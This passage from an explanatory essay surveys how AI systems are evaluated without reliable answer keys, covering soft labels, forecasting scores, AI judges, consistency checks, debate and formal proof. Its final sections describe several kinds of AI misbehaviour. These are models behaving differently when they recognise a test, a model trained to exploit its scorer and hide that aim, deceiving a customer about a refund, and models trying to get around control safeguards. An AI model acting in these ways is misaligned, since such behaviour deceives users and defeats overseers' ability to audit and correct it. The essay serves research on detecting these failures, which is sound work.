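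Some researchers discard the disputed items instead. Plank objects that this wastes data and can produce worse models. In a test, it also removes many of the hardest items, so a system's score may rise even though the system hasn't improved.

Plank prefers to keep the whole distribution of ratings, or *soft label*. Suppose six of ten raters call a comment offensive. One model gives "offensive" a probability of 60% and another gives it 99%. Both match the majority label, but only the first reflects the raters' disagreement. Cross-entropy, a standard penalty for assigning low probability to answers that people gave, is 0.67 for the first model and 1.85 for the second.

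Soft labels can also score a classifier that gives only yes-or-no answers. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used them this way for classifiers that detect anti-immigrant hate speech on TikTok. If k of an item's N annotators said yes, the item's soft label is (k + 1) / (N + 2). If three of four said yes, the label is 0.67, so flagging the item counts as 0.67 of a correct flag and 0.33 of a false alarm. Adding 1 and 2 in the formula keeps a few unanimous votes from counting as certainty.

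*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) gives soft labels some support, finding that training image classifiers on them helped more on the more ambiguous of two datasets. But that result concerns training, and a distribution of answers can still be a poor standard for a test. It includes careless answers, and if it comes from forced choices, it also has the distortion that Guerdan and colleagues describe.

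Soft labels also need many raters per item. If a population is evenly divided, five raters drawn from it will still appear to reach a clear verdict, splitting 4–1 or 5–0, in 38% of cases. Language models could supply extra ratings cheaply, but *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites research by Kulmizev and colleagues in which models' distributions only partly matched human disagreement. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) takes the simpler step of reporting results separately for items on which raters agreed and items on which they didn't. An evaluator can do this with existing data if the individual ratings were kept.

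A soft label can still hide the view of a small group. Suppose a fifth of raters belong to a group that a comment mocks, and 80% of them find it offensive, compared with 10% of everyone else. Only 24% of all raters then call it offensive, and that figure doesn't show that most of the mocked group do. Scoring against a stated group avoids this problem and makes the claim more precise by identifying whose judgement it reports, as in "80% of older readers found this demeaning". Högberg and colleagues similarly want developers to state the context in which a reference is reliable. They cite the developers of an early OpenAI model, who warned that the 40 contractors whose preferences shaped it were "clearly not representative" of its users.

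Deciding which group counts is difficult. A comment can concern several groups, even when one seems an obvious choice, as older readers do for a joke about age. Members of each group will also disagree among themselves. Each additional group needs enough raters for a reliable estimate, and someone has to collect personal information about them. Plank encourages researchers to publish raters' backgrounds where they can do so responsibly, so that others can try a different grouping.

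When raters disagree because a criterion is vague, the easiest remedy is usually to rewrite it. If the evaluator defines "offensive" as "the writer intended to hurt the reader", raters who had different definitions in mind can agree. They may then need more context, which the evaluator can also supply. Giving raters a clear "maybe" option also helps identify items that are still indeterminate.

But a new criterion may measure something less useful than the old one. Högberg and colleagues describe a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types with 74% accuracy. When the researchers merged these into five classes and trained a new model, accuracy rose to 92%. The higher figure is an improvement only if five classes are enough for choosing where a rover should land. Similarly, a definition based on the writer's intention would miss comments that hurt people by accident. And if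 the disagreement is about principle, whoever writes the definition decides it for everyone.

A "maybe" option also gives an evaluator a range for how common a fault is, rather than a single figure. If raters mark 12% of comments as offensive and 8% as "maybe", the share of offensive comments is between 12% and 20%, depending on how a forum treats the doubtful ones.

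## When nobody can yet check the answer

Some items have a correct judgement that nobody can supply yet. The outcome may be in the future, as with a forecast of next year's election. The work may be too difficult for any available expert to check, as with a long proof in a narrow branch of mathematics. Or the property may be hidden inside the system, as honesty is, because a false statement looks the same whether the system was mistaken or lying. In all these cases, evaluators need a substitute for the reference judgement. Most can reveal errors, but few can establish that an answer is right.

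### Forecasts after the event

A forecast gets its reference judgement once the event has happened or failed to happen. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

If the true probability is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of

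q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability, so forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. The term q(1 − q) is uncertainty that nobody can remove. Even a perfect forecaster averages 0.25 on coin tosses. Because the score depends on the questions as well as on skill, comparing forecasters fairly requires giving them all the same questions.

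A single outcome is weak evidence about a forecast, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so evaluators need averages over many questions. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a collection of yes-or-no questions about future events. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.152, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. The researchers used only questions published after the model's training data ended and limited its searches to articles older than each question, because the model might otherwise have remembered or looked up the outcome.

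The questions appeared between May and July 2026, so they had to resolve within months for anyone to score them. Good results on such questions don't show that the same forecaster would do well on events in 2040.

### Rules for refusing to publish a ranking

Investment returns arrive late and depend heavily on luck. Suppose an AI fund manager truly beats the market by 2 percentage points a year, and luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 10 points to each year's result. It would take (1.96 × 10 / 2)² ≈ 96 years of results to reduce the 95% margin of error on the average to 2 points.

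Developers can't wait that long, so they may ask AI judges to score the written reasons for each investment. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) sets rules for deciding when such scores are fit to publish. Four language models made cryptocurrency trades in 1,000 simulated rounds. In each round, a model saw an hour of prices, its portfolio and its risk limits, then explained its decision. Three AI judges scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on six dimensions.

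Before collecting any data, the researchers fixed thresholds for weighted kappa, averaged over the three pairs of judges.

| Average kappa | What the researchers may publish |
|---|---|
| 0.4 or more | A ranking |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | An account of the measurement problem, but no ranking |
| Below 0.2 | Only an account of what went wrong |

The thresholds apply to the total and to each dimension separately. Agreement was 0.72 on the total and between 0.60 and 0.94 on five of the dimensions, but only 0.20 on awareness of constraints, such as limits on borrowing. Applying the thresholds only to the total would have allowed a ranking on that dimension too.

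One likely cause was a vague scoring guide. The researchers rewrote it so that top marks required explicit arithmetic on cash, exposure and borrowing, and had one judge rescore 120 explanations. The top-scoring model on that dimension changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Qwen3. With only one judge, the experiment can't show whether the new guide improves agreement between judges.

Chang and colleagues also removed each judge in turn to see whether the overall ranking changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed first, even without Claude as a judge. The other three models' averages were within 0.03 points of one another, and their order depended on the judges, so the researchers did not rank them.

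To look for mistakes that all the judges shared, the researchers planted 50 explanations that were long, confident and wrong, and 50 that were short and correct. Ordinary explanations averaged 4.35. The wrong ones scored low, as they should, averaging 1.44, but the correct ones averaged only 1.54. All three judges underrated the short, correct explanations, and the high kappa did not reveal this.

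Chang and colleagues attribute the low scores to brevity, saying that the judges sharply penalize explanations under about 60 words. Their other results don't fit this explanation. Gemini used fewer than 60 words in 84% of its ordinary explanations and GPT-5.5 in only 3%, yet their average scores differed by 0.009. If brevity alone lowered scores by 2.81 points, Gemini would have trailed by more than two points. The judges may have reacted to something else in the planted texts, such as the lack of hedging, since one of the six dimensions was the handling of uncertainty. The test shows that these judges can badly underrate a correct explanation, but it doesn't show why.

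These rules can stop a weak claim from being published, but a claim that passes them may still be wrong. Chang and colleagues don't treat Claude's first place as evidence that it invests well. They don't think a panel of human experts would settle the matter, because experts can't see future returns either and may also prefer a polished memo.

### Screening judges before experts have graded anything

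Sometimes experts could check the answers but haven't had time. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with an AI coach for dental hygiene students, described in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*. They trained two small language models to give feedback, and five AI judges scored the feedback on seven properties. Three of the judges could run on the institution's own computers, and the other two were commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

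The screening checked for missing or unusable scores, compared the three local judges with the two commercial ones, and tested whether any judge favoured models from its own family. It also tested whether the choice between the two coaches depended on the judge.

It found some problems that average scores would have hidden. One coach sometimes failed to stop writing, and 35 of its responses ran to the length limit, nearly always with repeated, unrelated or invented text. These known faults provided a small test of the judges. Four of the five judges gave these responses much lower relevance scores, but the fifth, Granite-4.2-30B, scored them almost the same as other responses (0.98 against 0.99).

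Hallucination flags varied even more. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39% of one coach's responses, while Granite-4.2-30B flagged 4.5% of them. Across both coaches, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39 responses that no other judge flagged. These may be inventions that the others missed, or false alarms. In total, 67 of the 400 responses had a flag from only one of the five judges, so a dental expert could check those first.

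The comparison with the commercial judges is weaker evidence. A local judge passed for a property if its agreement with them was not significantly lower than their agreement with each other. Under this rule, noisy data makes it easier to pass. On relevance, for example, Gemma-4-31B-it's correlation with the commercial judges was 0.16 lower than their correlation with each other, but it passed because the 95% interval for the difference, −0.36 to +0.01, included zero. The commercial judges are also a doubtful standard, since one of them raised all those unsupported flags.

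The two coaches did not differ on any property under the rule the researchers had adopted. Scores varied much more between judges than between coaches. The same coach's average score for correctness ranged from 0.73 to 0.95 depending on the judge, while no judge scored the two coaches more than 0.04 apart. A language model had written the reference answers for correctness and completeness, and no expert had checked them. DeShong and colleagues therefore present the scores as a demonstration of the procedure. They propose a final stage in which experts grade responses without seeing the judges' scores, but have not yet carried it out.

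### Consistency checks

When nobody can check an individual answer, evaluators can still check whether several answers are consistent. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 30% chance of winning by at least one point and a 40% chance of winning by at least five, the two forecasts can't both be right, because every win by at least five points is also a win by at least one.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) state the general rule in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Some questions are related in a way that limits which combinations of answers can be true. If a system gives a combination outside those limits, at least one of its answers is wrong. The check doesn't show which one, but it can show the minimum size of the error. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1. If a system's probabilities add up to 1.10, at least one of them is off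 by 0.05 or more.

Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes any check that compares an event with its opposite, or a question with a paraphrase, even though its answers contain no information about the future. A system can also pass by being consistently wrong, for example by rating both a losing chess position and its mirror image as winning.

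Chess is a good test because programs play better than any person, so people can't reliably correct a program's individual judgements. Fluri and colleagues ran four checks on Leela Chess Zero, a program that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). One check swapped White's and Black's pieces, which should leave the rating for the player to move unchanged. Another rotated or reflected positions without pawns. The other two compared ratings before and after the only legal move, and before and after the move the program recommended.

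Rotating or reflecting the board changed the rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 positions, and swapping the sides did so in 0.01% of 400,000. Some failures were severe: in one position, the program estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% before its recommended move and 0% after it. A search for inconsistent positions found up to nine times more large failures than random sampling did. The failure rate on random positions is therefore a poor guide to what an opponent could find by looking for weaknesses.

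Two older language models did worse on the same kind of test. In 11% of cases, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail to 78 of 1,560 defendants but would have granted it if their criminal records had been worse. We can tell that the model's decisions in these 78 cases were unsound without knowing the right ones.

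Newer models do better on simple consistency checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested could handle questions with mutually exclusive or nested outcomes. But inconsistencies persist when a system answers each question separately. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, the GPT-5.1 forecaster's probabilities for an event and its opposite typically missed the correct total of 100% by about 22 percentage points (a mean squared error of 0.047).

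The rule behind a check also has to be right. For example, if a paraphrase slightly changes a deadline, it becomes a different question, so different answers would be reasonable. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand and acknowledge that they may have missed some faulty ones.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

A system's consistency could still be useful evidence about its accuracy if the two usually rise and fall together. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with questions that had already resolved. They measured inconsistency by the profit that somebody could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For an event with a forecast of p and its opposite with a forecast of r, this is

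−2 log[√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r)].

Forecasts of 50% and 60% miss the correct total by 10 points and give about 0.01. Forecasts of 89% and 1% miss it by the same amount but give about 0.06. This makes sense because moving a forecast from 1% to 11% multiplies it by eleven, while moving one from 50% to 60% increases it by only a fifth.

Some checks tracked accuracy closely. One tested whether a forecaster's probability that two events both happen equalled its probability for the first times its probability for the second if the first happens. Violations of this rule correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions, so less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate. For the check on an event and its opposite, the correlation was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other.

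The study compared only a few forecasters, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so part of the correlation may come from general ability. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to make them more consistent. It improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or on accuracy.

Adjusting forecasts to make them consistent can make a good forecast worse. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and its opposite 50%. The nearest consistent pair is 70% and 30%. If the event happens, the adjustment has improved the forecast for the opposite, but the Brier score for the event itself worsens from 0.01 to 0.09. The adjustment spreads the error over both forecasts because consistency alone doesn't show which one was wrong.

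Yuan and colleagues compared several ways to reconcile conflicting forecasts. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations where probabilities should add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask a language model to reconcile them, without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten separate runs | −6.6% | −42% |
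| Train a model to reconcile them using the reasoning behind each forecast | −9.3% | −86% |

One of the two methods that removed every violation improved accuracy, while the other reduced it. The most accurate method left some violations. When the researchers withheld the written reasoning from their trained model, the improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. The reasoning probably helps because it contains evidence about which of the conflicting forecasts to trust.

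### Non-experts as supervisors

Researchers can use consistency checks to look for mistakes in a system that nobody can fully check. They can also test how well people supervise a system that has more knowledge than they do. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment using a model that has more knowledge of a task than a typical person but less than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable work from the model without any help from experts, who grade the results at the end.

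For example, people without medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a chatbot by asking it the same question in several ways and accepting only answers that stay consistent. A physician can then check whether the advice is sound, which they can't do themselves. If a method works repeatedly in such tests, there is some reason to trust it on tasks that no expert can grade.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified trial with multiple-choice questions, using the known answers in place of experts. Participants answered exam questions on specialised subjects, or questions about a long story they had five minutes to examine. With a chatbot's help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had without help.

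Each task had five participants and 100 questions. The results leave out one participant per task, whom the researchers didn't count as a non-expert because that person scored much higher than the others without the chatbot (84% against 57% on the exam questions). The exclusion fits the design but leaves four people per task. The chatbot often made mistakes, but it wasn't trying to mislead anyone, and a chatbot that was would be harder to supervise.

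Later researchers have applied the design to other work. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who ask an AI system to build software but cannot program. Success is measured by how much of the gap between non-expert and expert supervisors a method closes. If the software meets 50% of the requirements when an unaided non-expert supervises, 90% when an expert does, and 80% when a non-expert uses the new method, the method has closed three-quarters of the gap.

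One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Each side is meant to expose the other's errors. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They had about half of the judges start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

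| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after questioning one AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people in an earlier experiment often made mistakes because an adviser that argued for the wrong answer half of the time had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to bring up that evidence.

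The statistically significant improvement for people is evidence that debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but their final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, which would give a margin of error of about 10 points. The group that questioned one adviser started about 10 points higher than the debate group, so it had fewer mistaken beliefs to correct. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's gain is only just significant, and Claude Sonnet 4's loss is not significant.

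Success in these experiments may not carry over to more capable systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes research from 2025 that compared oversight methods in four games. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but every method worked less often as the system grew stronger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

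Some researchers try to prove in advance how often a method will fail. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* bases its guarantees on two rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose these are 20% and 5%. A false claim then survives one round of checking at most 25% of the time, and five independent rounds about 0.1% of the time. But if a person who misunderstands a point in one round misunderstands it in every round, adding rounds can't reduce the risk below 5%. The guarantee therefore depends on accurate estimates of both rates and on the rounds being independent.

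### Formal proof

In mathematics and some kinds of programming, a machine can check the answer. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small core program then checks that every step follows from earlier steps or accepted axioms. If the proof passes, mathematicians don't have to follow the argument themselves, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

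Benchmarks such as FrontierMath depend on stored answers, which can be wrong. A proof assistant checks the argument directly, so it needs no stored answer.

A proof checker only checks the theorem as someone has written it in the formal language. Suppose an AI system must write a program that sorts a list, and the formal requirement is that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof of this would be valid. The requirement should also have included the condition that the output contain the same entries as the input. Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem, since any conclusion follows from them.

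Experts therefore still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, because a statement of a few lines can need a proof of several hundred pages. The method helps little with properties that nobody can define formally. A program can prove that a dose calculator never outputs a dose above a stated limit, but no one can write a theorem stating that a clinical note is clear or that a reply is kind.

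An AI-written proof that nobody has put into a formal language still needs expert review, even if many other proofs by the same system have passed a formal check. Those successes are evidence about the system's ability, but any single proof can contain a mistake. The unformalised proofs may also be the hardest to formalise, so the system's record on other proofs could be a poor guide to them.

### Properties hidden inside the system

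A correct answer doesn't show why a system gave it. An AI agent that follows its instructions during a test may do so because it was trained to be reliable, or because it has recognised the test. Asking the agent for its reasons doesn't resolve this, because its explanation is more output that doesn't show why the agent gave it. Chang and colleagues point out that their models' explanations may be justifications composed after the decision.

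Consistency checks might help detect lies when nobody can check the answer, since lies are harder to keep consistent than the truth. Fluri and colleagues suggested this use but did not test it. A contradiction shows that at least one of the statements is false, but the system may have made a mistake rather than lied. A capable system could also avoid contradictions by telling the same lie every time.

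Researchers can create an answer key by planting a hidden trait in a model. They train the model to have a particular aim, teach it not to mention that aim, and ask auditors who don't know about it to find out what is wrong. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this at Anthropic in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Teams that could inspect the model's internal workings and training data discovered the aim, while a team that could only talk to the model did not. Such a test can therefore compare auditing methods as well as auditors.

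A good test also includes models without a planted trait, because auditors who expect to find something may report a trait that isn't there. The results are usually imprecise, since each trait requires a separately trained model and so tests include few traits. If auditors find eight of ten planted traits, the 95% interval for their success rate runs from 49% to 94%.

### From planted traits to natural ones

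Auditors who can find planted traits may still miss traits that arise by accident in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a trait through brief extra training on material about one subject, which may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops gradually. An accidental trait may also appear only in rare situations, or be one that auditors haven't thought to look for.

The difference between planted and natural traits matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful trait, and that auditors wrongly report a trait in 10% of harmless models. If they detect 80% of harmful traits, a clean report lowers the chance from 10% to about 2%. If they detect 80% of planted traits but only 30% of natural ones, a clean report lowers the chance of a natural trait only to 8%.

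*ValueBlindBench* unintentionally shows how planted cases can mislead. Its planted short explanations scored far below average, but Gemini's ordinary explanations, most of which were just as short, scored about as well as other models' longer ones. An estimate of how the judges score short explanations, based on the planted ones, would have been off by more than two points on a five-point scale.

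Researchers can test more directly whether detection rates for planted traits also apply to natural ones. They can plant the same trait by several methods and see whether the detection rate stays about the same. They can also keep old versions of models in which people later discovered an unintended fault, and give these to auditors who haven't heard about it. This second test uses natural traits, but only ones that somebody has found, which are probably easier to detect than those that everyone has missed.

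### Audits of conduct

Another kind of audit examines how a system behaves in many invented situations. Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic released in 2025, uses one language model to play the user and simulate the surroundings. Another model then reads the conversation and scores the tested system's behavior on many dimensions, such as deception and flattery. These scores form a profile of the system. Like any other AI judge, the scoring model needs validation on each dimension.

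The scores describe what a system does, which is weaker evidence of what it intends. If a system tells a simulated customer that a refund has gone through when it hasn't, readers can establish that the statement was false and that the system had seen the correct information. They can't be sure from the conversation alone that it meant to deceive. For many decisions this doesn't matter, since a shop wouldn't want a system that misinforms customers, whether deliberately or by mistake.

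If a system never deceives anyone in 1,000 test scenarios, the 95% upper limit on its rate of deception is still about 0.3%, or 3,000 deceptions in a million conversations. That limit also assumes that the scenarios resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in both, but a system that can recognise a simulated customer might behave differently with a real one.

Developers can partly avoid the question of intent by limiting what a system could do if its intentions were bad, for example by having a trusted program or a person approve risky actions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes research by Greenblatt and colleagues on safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them. Developers can test such safeguards by instructing a model to attack them, though the test is only as hard as the attacks the model can devise.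 Researchers have outlined how a developer might argue that these safeguards make a possibly untrustworthy model safe to release, but nobody has yet demonstrated a complete argument of this kind.
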